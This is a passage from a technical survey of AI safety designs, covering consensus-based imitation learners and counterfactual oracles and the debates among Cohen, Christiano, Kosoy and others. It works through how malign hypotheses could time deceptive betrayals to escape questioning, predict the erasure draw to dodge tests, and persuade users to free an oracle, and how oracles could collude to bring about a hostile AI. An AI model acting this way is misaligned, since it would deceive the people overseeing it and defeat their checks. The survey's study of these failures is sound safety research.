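The theorem's main attraction is that the designers do not need to recognise or describe $E$. The theorem also limits the steering model. If the simulators' favourite action would cause an unprecedented disaster, $\mu_E$ blocks that action too, and the agent calls its mentor. But the agent's models must be able to detect $E$ within their limits on time and memory, and the designers must trust the mentor not to cause it. Once the mentor has caused an event, the theorem no longer rules out the agent repeating it.

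Pessimism also does not make the agent behave like its mentor. Cohen and Hutter imagine a mentor who chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, where heads earns 1 point and tails earns half a point. They prove that for every $\beta$ the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half. The difference is welcome here, but it means that an event that is very unlikely but possible under the mentor can become certain under the agent.

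### Acting only where the models agree

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) drop rewards. Their agent tries only to act as a human demonstrator would. Each of its hypotheses is a policy the demonstrator might be following, and the agent updates the weights of these hypotheses only on actions the demonstrator chose.

The imitator ranks the policies by posterior weight. The $n$th policy joins the set of top policies, $\Pi^\alpha$, if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of the first $n$. A smaller $\alpha$ lets in more policies. The imitator then gives each action $a$ the lowest probability that any top policy gives it, and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator:

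$$\pi^i(a)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi^\alpha}\pi(a),\qquad \theta=1-\sum_a \pi^i(a).$$

If three top policies give "approve" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, they give "refuse" probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The imitator approves with probability 0.6, refuses with probability 0.1 and asks for help with probability 0.3.

If the true policy is in the set, the minimum probability for each action cannot exceed the true probability. The imitator therefore never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take, whatever the malign policies predict. For other actions, the total probability, including cases in which the demonstrator answers a question, is at most $1+\theta$ times the demonstrator's own.

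Write $w$ for the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy, $|\mathcal{A}|$ for the number of actions, and

$$s=|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

Cohen and colleagues prove the following results, all but the first two of which assume $\alpha<w$:

- The true policy stays in the top set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$.
- The expected sum of $\theta^3$ over all steps is at most $s$.
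- If the true policy stays in the set, the expected sum of the cubed differences between the imitator's unaided probabilities and the demonstrator's is at most $s/(1-\alpha/w)$. The difference at each step is the sum over actions of the gap in probability.
- Under the same condition, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the first $t$ steps under the imitator and under the demonstrator is at most $s^{1/3}t^{2/3}/(1-\alpha/w)^2-\log(1-\alpha/w)$.

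A further theorem concerns bad outcomes. Let $P_d$ be the probability of some outcome within $t$ steps if the demonstrator chose every action. The probability $P_i$ that it happens under the imitator while the true policy stays in the set satisfies

$$P_i\le\frac{t^2s}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2s}{27P_d}-3\log\log\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3P_d^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}.$$

This theorem and the one about divergence also assume that the world and the demonstrator respond to an action the same way no matter who chose it.

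All of these bounds apply from the first step, when the imitator knows nothing about the demonstrator, whereas BoMAI's theorem about benign models permits any finite number of bad episodes first. But the bounds can still be too weak to use. With two actions, $w=1/2$, $\alpha=0.1$ and only ten steps, the last theorem gives a limit below 1 only when $P_d$ is less than about $10^{-100}$, so it gives no useful limit for outcomes that the demonstrator would cause one time in a billion.

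The bound is weak because small increases in probability multiply over time. If the imitator has a 1% chance of asking at each step, the repeated factors of $1+\theta$ could multiply to about 21,000 after a thousand steps. An outcome impossible under the demonstrator remains impossible, so the design protects most clearly against actions the demonstrator would never take.

The query bound, like BoMAI's bound on exploration, does not limit the total number of questions. It also grows at least as fast as $1/w^4$, because $\alpha$ must be smaller than $w$. With an invented weight of $2^{-450}$ for the truth, $\alpha=2^{-457}$ and two possible actions, the bound is about $10^{550}$. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $w$ a weakness and do not know whether a better proof could remove it.

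Their simulation needed far fewer questions than the theorem's limit. A demonstrator at a travel agency picks four yes-or-no features of a restaurant for each of three clients, who quit if the pattern of recommendations clearly differs from the one they want. The imitator considers $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ possible demonstrators. With $\alpha=10^{-14}$, it asked for help about 487 times on average in runs of 32,768 steps, and no client quit in 20 runs. The theorem's limit for this example is about $2\times10^{50}$ questions if the possible demonstrators start with equal weight.

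### Three hypotheses and two questions

In a smaller example of how the rule handles a lie, an imitator decides whether to approve requests to install software. It has three hypotheses about the demonstrator, and each predicts a definite answer. The malign hypothesis starts with a weight of 0.7, the true one with 0.2 and a crude one with 0.1. With $\alpha=0.01$, all three are in the top set.

| Request | Malign | True | Crude | What happens | Weights afterwards |
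|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | approve | approve | approve | The imitator approves | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 |
| 50 | approve | approve | refuse | It asks, and the demonstrator approves | 0.78, 0.22, 0 |
| 51–899 | approve | approve | – | The imitator approves | 0.78, 0.22, 0 |
| 900 | approve | refuse | – | It asks, and the demonstrator refuses | 0, 1, 0 |

Request 900 is for a dangerous program. A MAP predictor would have approved it, and a Bayes mixture would have given approval a 78% probability. The imitator asks instead, and the answer eliminates the malign hypothesis. Two questions are enough for three hypotheses. In general, if $N$ hypotheses each predict definite answers and stay in the set until they make an error, every question eliminates at least one, so the imitator asks at most $N-1$ times.

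Setting $\alpha$ too high can exclude the true hypothesis from the set. With $\alpha=0.3$, the true hypothesis would need a weight of at least 0.27 to join, because it and the malign one together hold 0.9. It has only 0.2, so the malign hypothesis would be alone in the set from the start, and the imitator would approve request 900 without asking. The designers have to choose $\alpha$ without knowing the true policy's weight, and Cohen and colleagues give no general advice on estimating it. If no hypothesis in the imitator's class matches the demonstrator, none of the theorems apply.

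Hypotheses that give probabilities allow a subtler attack. Suppose the demonstrator approves half of the time and a malign hypothesis predicts approval with probability 0.7. The imitator approves with probability 0.5, refuses with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2. The demonstrator approves half of the time when asked, so the overall chance of approval is 0.6. The simulators have raised it by ten percentage points. One question would change the odds between the two hypotheses but wouldn't settle which was true.

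### How many malign hypotheses outrank the truth

Michael Cohen (2021), in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, presented the imitator as an answer to the problem that a learning process may select a model with goals of its own. Paul Christiano replied with a hard case in which there are $N$ hypotheses about the demonstrator, one of them true, and $N$ decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, every false hypothesis makes the same catastrophic prediction. On each of the others, a single false hypothesis disagrees with all the rest. The imitator cannot tell whether the hypothesis that disagrees is the true one, so it has to ask for help every time.

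If the hypotheses start with equal weight, $N$ is $1/w$, so the number of questions can grow in proportion to $1/w$. Christiano thought $w$ was probably less than $2^{-10^{14}}$. Cohen agreed that no method could do better in this case and that his own bound was worse.

But Cohen thought the case was unrealistic, at least early on. If the agent first observed a paragraph of English, he would expect at least half of the models ranked above the true one to have predicted something else. As long as observations keep halving the number of these rivals, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of $1/w$. Eventually, though, the remaining rivals might all be able to predict the demonstrator correctly and make errors only deliberately. From then on, Cohen expected the number of questions to depend on the ratio of the malign models' weight to the true model's weight. He thought a number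 of questions proportional to this ratio would be acceptable.

Christiano would not be surprised if, with models a trillion bits long, an honest model needed 100 more bits than an effective malign one. The malign model's prior weight would then be $2^{100}$ times the honest one's, and the agent could not feasibly ask the roughly $10^{30}$ questions required. Cohen's best guess was still that the honest model would be shorter, because it does not have to encode a betrayal.

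He also pointed out that a malign model's weight does not by itself increase the number of questions the agent asks. If one malign model has $2^{100}$ times the weight of the truth, a small enough $\alpha$ keeps the truth in the set, and one question exposes the betrayal. Christiano answered that if one malign program is 100 bits shorter than the honest program, there should be around $2^{100}$ malign programs shorter than the honest one, since anyone can add bits to a short program. Cohen accepted this, but the added bits would have to change when each program betrays, because one question would eliminate all the programs that betray at the same moment.

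Cohen and Christiano therefore argued about whether simulators would spread out their betrayals. Cohen thought the simulators would favour the most important moments, so their betrayals would often coincide. He reasoned that spreading out would help malign models as a group by making the humans unwilling to answer more questions, but no single model would gain from sacrificing itself. Christiano replied that a competent attacker would avoid any moment at which it expected a question. If the humans will answer only a billion questions and there are two billion attackers, the agent cannot ask for help at all of the best two billion opportunities.

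Cohen answered that the imitator asks whenever a model's prediction differs from the others in the set, rather than allocating questions in advance. While the true model is in the set, an attacker therefore cannot find a time when a differing prediction would go unquestioned. The attackers' best hope is for the operators to tire of the questions and raise $\alpha$. That seems right about the algorithm, but the system also depends on the operators' patience, which $10^{30}$ questions would exhaust.

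Evan Hubinger, who introduced the term "inner alignment", suggested that malign models might instead coordinate, predicting perfectly until the truth fell out of the top set and then all making harmful predictions at once. Cohen replied that a small enough $\alpha$ makes this very unlikely ever to happen, which is the imitator's first guarantee. This left open how long it would take, with an $\alpha$ that small, before the imitator rarely asked for help.

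Christiano also wanted a guarantee that the imitator would be only slightly more likely than the demonstrator to cause a catastrophe. Cohen thought the design could probably provide one, but he had not proved it. He was 75% confident that the bounds were loose because of the proof and not the algorithm.

### Kosoy's rule and her combined prior

In a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Vanessa Kosoy proposed a rule for when a predictor should ask for help. The number of times it asks depends on the malign hypotheses' share of the prior. The predictor predicts yes-or-no answers, and its hypotheses all make definite predictions. Kosoy assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least $\delta$ and that all malign hypotheses together have at most $\varepsilon$. The predictor starts by discarding every hypothesis with a weight below $\delta$. At each step,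 it adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict each answer. It gives an answer without asking only if that answer leads by more than $\varepsilon$ or no surviving hypothesis predicts the other.

Removing the malign hypotheses could not reverse a lead of more than $\varepsilon$. The predictor therefore acts without asking for help only when either a predictor without malign hypotheses would give the same answer or every surviving hypothesis, including the true one, agrees.

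The number of questions is roughly

$$O\!\left(\log\frac1\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}\right).$$

While the total surviving weight is much larger than $\varepsilon$, the agent asks a question only when the two answers have nearly equal support, so the demonstrator's reply eliminates about half of the weight. Once the surviving weight is close to $\varepsilon$, each question still removes at least one hypothesis of weight at least $\delta$. With $\varepsilon=2^{-20}$ and $\delta=2^{-30}$, the formula gives about 20 questions in the early stage and 1,024 afterwards. Christiano agreed that this settled the case of definite predictions. For demonstrators who act at random, he expected the second term to become $(\varepsilon/\delta)^2$.

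The number of questions then depends on $\varepsilon/\delta$, and Christiano assigned significant probability to its being $2^{100}$ or more. Kosoy conceded the point, writing that a simulation hypothesis could be a very powerful explanation of why the AI found itself in a situation suitable for an attack, "thereby compressing the 'bridge rules' by a lot". Asking for help therefore doesn't remove the disadvantage of a longer bridge rule. If the true hypothesis needs 100 more bits to specify the bridge rule than simulators need, the agent has to ask an enormous number of questions.

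Kosoy suggested changing the prior so that a short bridge rule would no longer be such an advantage. Her combined prior generates a hypothesis in stages:

1. Draw a program from the universal prior.
2. Draw a number of states, $n$, from a distribution that often gives large values, such as one proportional to $n^{-1-s}$ with a very small $s$.
3. Build a finite automaton with $n$ states and a random transition table. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads symbols one at a time and moves between its states as the table directs.
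4. Feed the program's output through the automaton.

The program represents physics, which may be simple to describe but take a lot of computation. The automaton represents the bridge rule, which should be easy to compute even if it is complicated to describe. Kosoy argued that simulators would lose their advantage because every hypothesis already has a large allowance for its bridge rule. She hoped for a theorem that two agents with this prior would reach similar beliefs if they were in the same universe and had roughly the same information, but she did not prove one.

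Christiano had considered something similar and found a problem. A "giant" universe could run every possible program, and the bridge rule could select the one with the desired output, which would hide the program's complexity in the part of the hypothesis that carries no penalty. Kosoy answered that the automaton does carry a penalty. If the selection needs $n$ particular states within a random automaton of $m$ states, the probability of finding them is about $m^{-n}$, far less than the $2^{-n}$ for an $n$-bit program.

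Her calculation seems to count against the proposal as well. If the true bridge rule needs particular states, each one adds as many bits to the physical hypothesis as it would to any other. With $m=1{,}000$, fifty such states would add about 500 bits, twice the invented figure for finding the roof camera. Simulators who deliver the data ready-made would need hardly any such states. The combined prior helps only if reading the camera takes fewer bits with a random automaton than with a program, and Kosoy's sketch does not show that it would.

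Christiano worried more broadly that bridge rules are only one of the prior's faults. Simulators could also exploit the anthropic update and the choice of programming language, and he doubted that anyone could find every fault in advance. He preferred to make the learner as good at reasoning as the simulators. If someone inside a hypothesis notices that certain decisions matter more, the learner should notice too and adjust its beliefs. Kosoy thought most faults would do little harm. A prior biased towards some kind of universe would favour simulators from such universes, but those simulators would tend to share the bias and so aim at the wrong targets.

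### When many systems stop at once

Simulators who cannot get the agent to act on a lie can still choose when it asks a question. Kosoy's analysis assumes that asking never makes safe behaviour unsafe, though she noted that people should question this assumption. Christiano asked whether all the well-behaved systems might stop and wait at the same time.

Suppose a thousand power stations use imitators with the same prior and similar experience. If a malign hypothesis were in all of their top sets, it could predict an odd action in every station at the same minute, and the engineers would face a thousand questions at once. The hypothesis would lose its weight when they answered, but a blackout might already have begun. Simulators could cause this even if the consensus rule never accepted a false prediction.

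In response, Kosoy proposed starting with a single AI project to research how to organise the world, instead of trillions of robots that all need supervision. This avoids the problem of many systems stopping at once. But the project will have to solve that problem if it recommends deploying many systems, and other developers may deploy theirs before it reports.

### From Bayesian learners to neural networks

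Both of Cohen's designs need a ranked list of hypotheses. Hubinger objected that neural network training usually adjusts a single network step by step, which resembles finding the most probable (MAP) model more than keeping a posterior over many. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points, but Hubinger pointed to evidence that networks trained by the same process tend to behave alike. If they share an error, they will not disagree about it, and the system will not ask for help. Cohen accepted that such an ensemble might have correlated errors and claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

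Cohen and Hutter are more optimistic about imitation in general. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* argues that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, and replies to six arguments that they might, most of which involve a subroutine inside the learner. Another commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* doubted that safe imitators would be enough, because an imitator cannot do much better than its demonstrator. If other methods produce superhuman systems, developers will have a strong incentive to use those instead.

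## Counterfactual oracles

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Unlike an imitator, it could do much better than any human, because its answers can be checked against later events even if nobody could have produced them. But an oracle can still cause harm, since people read its answers and act on them.

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed the counterfactual oracle in 2017 to remove one motive for such harm, and revised the proposal in 2018. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) notes that an oracle rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions, like the bank failure forecast described earlier. An oracle with a lot of freedom in how it phrases its answers may well find a self-fulfilling one, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out. A very capable oracle might even write answers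 that persuade its users to release it.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

The design removes the motive by paying the oracle only when its answer has had no readers:

1. A user asks about something that an automatic system will later be able to measure, such as the price of wheat on a given day.
2. The oracle writes its answer inside a sealed system.
3. A random device then decides whether to hide the answer from everyone. It does so with a small probability $p$, and the oracle can neither predict nor influence the result.
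4. If the device hides the answer, an erasure event has occurred. The automatic system waits for the outcome, compares it with the hidden answer and pays a reward for accuracy.
5. If the device does not hide the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and its episode ends. Only then does the user read the answer.

Let $E$ be the erasure event, $V$ the outcome and $S(a,V)$ the score for answer $a$. The reward is

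$$R(a)=I_E\,S(a,V),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the device erases the answer and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[R(a)]=p\;\mathbb{E}[S(a,V)\mid E].$$

The factor $p$ is the same for every answer, because the oracle cannot influence the device. A hidden answer cannot influence the outcome either, so $V$ has the same distribution whatever the oracle wrote. The oracle therefore gets the most reward by giving the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it. It has to answer before the draw, so it gives the same answer when somebody does read it.

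*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design with a twin network, a diagram that contains two copies of the world. People read the oracle's answer in the actual world but not in the counterfactual one, and the reward depends only on the counterfactual one. No path in the diagram leads from the actual world to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world.

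The argument also requires the oracle to be myopic, like BoMAI. One reader of the proposal imagined an oracle that answers every question with a message persuading the user to set it free. The user would eventually read the message, and the freed oracle could then maximize its own reward. Armstrong replied that the oracle's episode ends before the user reads anything, so its release would come too late to affect the reward it is maximizing.

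### Two forecasts that publication would change

Suppose a government asks what percentage of filling stations will run dry over a holiday weekend. Without a forecast, the figure would average 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A published forecast of 10% would not change anyone's behaviour. A forecast of 100% would send every driver out to fill up at once, and every station would run dry. If the score is minus the squared error, the two answers have these expected scores:

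| Answer | If people read it | If the device erases it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −9 | −9 |
| 100% | 0 | −8,109 |

An oracle scored on its published forecasts scores highest by forecasting a total shortage, because the panic it causes is easier to predict than an ordinary weekend. A counterfactual oracle is scored only when its answer is hidden, which happens with probability $p$. With $p=0.01$, it expects a reward of −0.09 for answering 10% and −81.09 for answering 100%, so it answers 10%.

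That answer would still be accurate if it were published, but publishing a warning can prevent the harm it predicts. Suppose an epidemic would infect 10,000 people if nobody saw a forecast, and officials who read a forecast of $x$ infections take precautions that prevent $0.6x$ of them. A counterfactual oracle forecasts 10,000, the officials act, and 4,000 people fall ill. A forecast of 6,250 would have been correct, since $10{,}000-0.6\times6{,}250=6{,}250$.

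The counterfactual forecast is off by 6,000, but it shows the officials what would happen if they did nothing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* argues that questions about future risks should be answered with self-defeating predictions like this one.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) disagrees. Anyone who has read the answer knows that the premise "nobody reads this answer" is false, so if the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer describes the wrong world. The paper instead asks what will happen once someone has read the answer. A reported probability $q$ for an event $B$, given background conditions $A$, then has to satisfy

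$$P(B\mid A,\ \text{answer}=q)=q.$$

This equation usually has several solutions, and an oracle that chooses among them decides what will happen. In the fuel example, both 10% and 100% would pass an equivalent test. Armstrong and O'Rorke's question has a single correct answer, but the user has to work out how far the real outcome will differ from that answer.

### Choosing from a short list

The low-bandwidth oracle, a second design from the same proposal, picks one answer from a short list of acceptable answers written by people. They read the answer and reward the oracle based on what happens next. Its answers can still be self-confirming, but the oracle has little room to manipulate anyone, because even a choice among a million answers conveys only about 20 bits, less than a short sentence does.

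Armstrong gave an example in *Contest*, his 2019 offer of prizes for good questions to put to either oracle. A funder has a million AI safety projects to choose from. The oracle names team A, the funder picks team B at random, and the oracle gets a reward if the funder judges after a year that A did better. A counterfactual oracle could answer a similar question. The funder commits to picking two teams at random if the device erases the answer and comparing their results after a year. The oracle predicts which team would most consistently beat the others.

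Splitting a long answer among several low-bandwidth oracles brings back some of the risk. If one oracle supplies the first five bits and another the last five, and the user can check only the complete answer, each could supply half of a harmful message. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore recommend questions with parts that the user can check one at a time.

### Prediction without a reward

In 2019, Christiano asked whether the design needed a reward, and Armstrong found that an ordinary sequence predictor could do the same job. The predictor receives a series of observations and predicts each one. Whenever the device hides a prediction, the machine adds a special symbol $e$ to the history. The predictor always calculates the most likely next observation given the history so far followed by $e$, whether or not anyone will read the prediction.

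If no information leaks out, the next observation $o_n$ must have the same probability whatever the hidden prediction was. Writing $h$ for the history and $\hat o$ and $\hat o'$ for any two predictions, Armstrong requires

$$P(o_n\mid h,e,\hat o)=P(o_n\mid h,e,\hat o').$$

The user can also run the predictor without the symbol and compare the results. In the epidemic example, it would give 10,000 with the symbol and 6,250 without it, a gap that indicates publishing the prediction affects the outcome.

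Armstrong extended the method to systems that act on the world. The designers choose a default action $\hat a$ and a route of influence $b$ that the system should ignore, such as whether somebody presses its off switch. The system then picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_\beta P(b=\beta\mid \hat a,h)\;\mathbb{E}\left[S(o_n,a)\mid b=\beta,a,h\right],$$

where $\beta$ ranges over the possible values of $b$. It plans as though the off switch would behave as it does under the default action, whatever the system in fact does. The oracle is the special case in which the ignored route is people reading the prediction.

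Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the design in terms of an existing practice, supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples paired with the right answers, called labels. The labels must come from a process that the oracle's answers cannot influence. The oracle keeps learning while people use it, and a random draw selects the episodes it learns from. An erasure event means that the draw has selected the current episode for training.

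Christiano had earlier described the same arrangement for human judges in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Developers usually train a system first and deploy it later, when the world may have changed or the training examples may prove unrepresentative. If training cases are instead selected by a draw that the learner cannot predict and that happens after it has answered, any case might become a training case. Christiano concludes that the training cases cannot differ noticeably from the rest, so a learner that behaves well on them must also behave well elsewhere.

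This interpretation also corrects a flaw in the reward. The original design gives a reward of zero whenever somebody reads the answer. With $p=0.01$, a learner that treated those zeros as feedback would get about 99 meaningless scores for each real one. In the fuel example, zero is the highest possible score, so every answer that somebody read would look perfect. One participant in the discussion of the design suggested skipping the learning step in episodes where somebody reads the answer.

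### A lie that somebody will probably read

Armstrong and O'Rorke's argument covers what an oracle gains from an answer, but not which hypothesis the oracle should use to predict the erased world. The one-deviation test examines that choice. A malign hypothesis can match the outcomes of all the erased episodes so far, just as the true one does. Dai lists such an attack among the problems the design leaves open. The oracle might come to believe that it is probably in a simulation whose operators will change its training signal at some point, and answer accordingly.

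The calculation below is an inference from the design, not a result that Armstrong, O'Rorke or Dai published. It assumes that:

- every hypothesis gives definite answers, so a single failed test eliminates it;
- the malign hypothesis determines the oracle's answers until it fails a test;
- the oracle tests every erased answer before it takes the next question, and never learns from an answer that somebody has read;
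- the simulators cannot foresee the draw;
- readers cannot recognise a false answer for themselves.

Under these assumptions, the oracle tests a false answer with probability $p$, and a reader sees it with probability $1-p$. With $p=0.01$, a single false answer has a 99% chance of reaching a reader.

A hypothesis that lies every time survives $n$ lies with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.01$ this falls to one half when

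$$n=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.99}\approx 69.$$

There is therefore about an even chance that people would read at least 69 lies before the hypothesis is first tested, and on average they would read 99.

Raising $p$ catches lies sooner but leaves fewer answers to use:

| Erasure probability $p$ | Chance that someone reads a single lie | Average number of lies read before a test | Usable answers per 1,000 questions |
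|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 99 | 990 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 9 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.11 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.01 | 10 |

The chance that a lie reaches a reader and the share of answers that people can use are both $1-p$, so a user who wanted to limit that chance to one in a million could read only one answer in a million. The user also cannot test an important forecast before reading it, because the test is not complete until the event has happened.

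The third assumption is more reasonable than it may look. People can often see how a published forecast turned out, but an honest forecast can be wrong because people acted on it. In the epidemic example, an honest forecast of 10,000 would appear to be off by 6,000. Developers could safely score published answers about things that publication can't affect, such as the date of an eclipse. That would expose a lie after one use, although the reader would already have acted on it.

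Testing so few answers also weakens the general guarantee for Bayes mixtures. With the invented figures from the bit count, the mixture could make at most fifteen errors of 30 bits each, but that limit now applies only to errors in tested answers. With $p=0.01$, people could read an average of 1,485 lies before the fifteenth failed test.

If hypotheses give probabilities, simulators can lie less obviously. Suppose the true chance of an event is 50% each time and a malign hypothesis puts it at 60%. That hypothesis loses about 0.029 bits per test on average, so a 30-bit lead would last about 1,000 tests, or about 100,000 questions when $p=0.01$.

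Christiano's guarantee about training cases holds for frequent errors. If a learner gave false answers to a tenth of all questions, about ten of every hundred tested answers would be false. But if it gives one false answer in 10,000, at a moment the simulators have chosen, there is a 99% chance that the draw will not select that answer for testing.

The simulators would do even better if they could predict the draw. If the device gets its random numbers from a computer program, simulators who model our world closely enough can run the same program and lie only when somebody will read the answer, so no test would catch them. Christiano would be surprised if researchers needed a cryptographically secure generator, but he was thinking of ordinary learning systems. To resist simulators, the device would need a physical source of randomness whose results they could not calculate.

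The counterfactual oracle therefore fails the one-deviation test at any erasure rate that leaves it useful. It still stops the simulators from choosing among several self-confirming answers. Only one forecast is correct under the counterfactual rule, so the simulators have to predict falsely to steer the user, and doing so carries at least some risk of a test.

A low-bandwidth oracle does better if its list is harmless, because the simulators can only choose from the list. In the funding example, they could waste a year's money on the worst team. A short list of national policies would give no protection if one of them were disastrous.

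Christiano drew a similar distinction between incentives and learning in the comments on *Contest*. He wanted an argument that a model with the desired property exists and that training will find it, rather than an argument that manipulation earns no reward and that a model seeking reward will therefore not manipulate. Armstrong and O'Rorke's proof is the second kind of argument.

### Oracles that learn from one another

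Erasing one oracle's answer does not hide the answers of other oracles. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each consult a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its own answer but people still saw the other's. The two oracles can therefore settle on a self-confirming prediction even if neither takes its own influence into account.

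In the fuel example, suppose there are two oracles and a forecast of 100% from either is enough to cause a panic. If both forecast 100%, each is right even when its device hides its answer, because drivers have read the other's. With independent draws at $p=0.01$, the devices erase both answers only once in 10,000 weekends on average, so the panic forecast is correct in nearly every test. Both oracles could also settle on 10%, and the design doesn't determine which forecast they reach.

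The direct remedy is for all the oracles to share one random draw, so that their answers are erased together. This requires worldwide cooperation, including from people who make forecasting systems but do not call them oracles. Armstrong suggested changing the question so that each oracle assumes that every answer published during its forecast period is erased. The designers would then have to specify which systems' answers count. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly proposes imagining a world with no other AI predictors, or only ones that people ignore.

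Rubi and Johannes considered going further and asking about a world where the oracle does not exist. People in that world might build another oracle to get their answer. That oracle would predict a third oracle's answer, and the chain could again end in a self-confirming prediction. Ruling out every oracle avoids this, but the forecast would then describe a world very unlike ours, and nobody knows how to train a system on it. A commenter proposed keeping the oracles but supposing that nobody can ever read their predictions. Rubi and Johannes suggest imagining that a simpler system with fixed probabilities had answered, which would keep the imagined world closer to the real one.

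A single oracle can have the same problem with its own answers. Users whose answer is erased will probably ask again in different words. If they read the second answer before the outcome is known, it can influence the outcome used to score the first.

Evan Hubinger entered a scheme in *Contest* that depends on such follow-up questions. When the device erases an answer, a human answers the same question with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and the oracle's reward depends on how closely the two answers agree. Dai worried that the oracle might shape its answers to the smaller questions to make the human's final answer easier to predict. Hubinger considered rewarding the oracle only when the device had erased every answer in the tree of questions. Dai pointed out that the humans would then have to work through an exponentially large tree by hand, and Hubinger agreed this was a good point.

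### Text from a hostile future system

Some of the most useful questions require the oracle to predict a document. One entrant in *Contest* proposed that users make this commitment: if the device erases the answer, then a week later they will write their past selves the most helpful message they can. The oracle would predict that message, which could contain research results or the locations of coming disasters.

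The entrant also noted that a hostile AI might take over during that week in the erased world and write the message instead. An accurate oracle would then deliver the hostile AI's text to people in the real world, who could follow its instructions and build the same system early. A better prior would not prevent this, because the oracle's prediction is already correct.

Armstrong described another version in which the hostile AI bribes the oracle. The AI takes over in the erased world and makes the measured outcome match the oracle's prediction if the prediction contains a message that leads people to build a hostile AI sooner. Myopia does not prevent this, because the oracle can earn a high reward within its own episode by including the message.

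Overlapping forecasts could make the takeover happen earlier. Suppose a hostile AI would appear on Friday, and an oracle consulted on Thursday looks two days ahead. The Friday AI might use a message in the oracle's answer to get people to build a hostile AI on Thursday. That AI falls within the period Wednesday's oracle forecasts, so it can use that oracle's answer in the same way. In principle, this chain could run back for decades.

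Dai replied that the hostile AI has to be willing to accept a loss for no benefit in its own world. By the time it acts, the device has already hidden the answer in that world, and any gain goes to a version of the AI in the world where people read the answer. Decision theorists call this kind of choice counterfactual mugging, and they disagree about whether a rational agent would accept the loss. If the AI considers only what its acts cause in its own world, it won't bribe the oracle.

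Other replies suggest ways to shorten or break the chain. Users could ask only about the next few minutes, or agree on a date that no forecast may cross. They could also stop using an oracle with an $N$-day forecast for $N$ days after each erasure, and buy insurance against the lost answers. The entrant who raised the problem thought this last idea was a big improvement. It keeps further messages out of an erased world, although a hostile AI that arises there could still influence the forecast one step earlier in the chain.

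Restricting the oracle's possible answers also limits the hostile AI's influence. Suppose the AI has a 1% chance of arising within a month. If the oracle draws a whole message at random from its forecast, it has a 1% chance of delivering the AI's text. A commenter suggested asking only whether the future users have more than a 20% chance of answering "yes". The hostile AI can shift that probability by at most about one percentage point, so an answer of "above 20%" implies that the probability without a hostile AI is above 19%. This influence is small for each question but could accumulate over many.

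Armstrong first thought the chain could only hasten a hostile AI that would have arisen anyway. A reader asked whether two oracles with independent erasure events might cooperate to create a hostile AI that would reward them both. Each could include part of the plan because it expected the other to reason the same way and include the rest. Armstrong accepted this and added a warning that oracles able to cooperate without communicating could produce a hostile AI directly.

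### When erasure is very rare

A small $p$ preserves most of the answers, but it makes erasure rare, so exactly what the oracle assumes matters a great deal. Suppose the device erases one answer in a billion, and a fire, a war or some other disaster keeps everyone from reading an answer one time in a million. If the oracle assumes only that nobody reads its answer, a disaster is about a thousand times more likely to be the reason than an erasure. Its forecast of fuel supplies would then mostly describe the aftermath of a disaster.

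*Conditioning Predictive Models* uses a more precise condition, that a random number generator produced the number that means "ignore the predictor's output". This excludes the disasters, since they do not make that number more likely. But people in the erased world still know that an extremely unlikely event has deprived them of an answer they were counting on, so they may behave unusually.

Armstrong raised this problem when a reader suggested the oracle should assume the erasure of all its future answers, so that users could safely repeat their questions. With $p=0.01$, the chance of three erasures in a row is one in a million. The oracle would be predicting a world with very frustrated users. Armstrong preferred to discourage repeated questions.

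*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a design in which erasure happens only in the model the oracle uses for planning, so users can read every answer. The oracle has no hidden answers to check against outcomes, so it must learn from other data how the world would behave if an answer went unread. This corresponds to $p=0$ in the detection calculation. A false forecast about that unread case could go uncorrected for as long as people kept acting on the forecast.

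### What the oracle has learned to predict

Even a perfectly reliable erasure device does not determine which objective a trained system learns. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained on historical records of events its answers never influenced. It could have learned to predict either what will happen or what would happen without its answer, since both rules fit the records equally well. Training on erased episodes can separate the two rules. In the epidemic example, the first gives 6,250 and the second 10,000, and the outcomes of erased episodes favour 10,000. Rubi and Johannes note that this training is slow and expensive, and that it ignores most of what happens.

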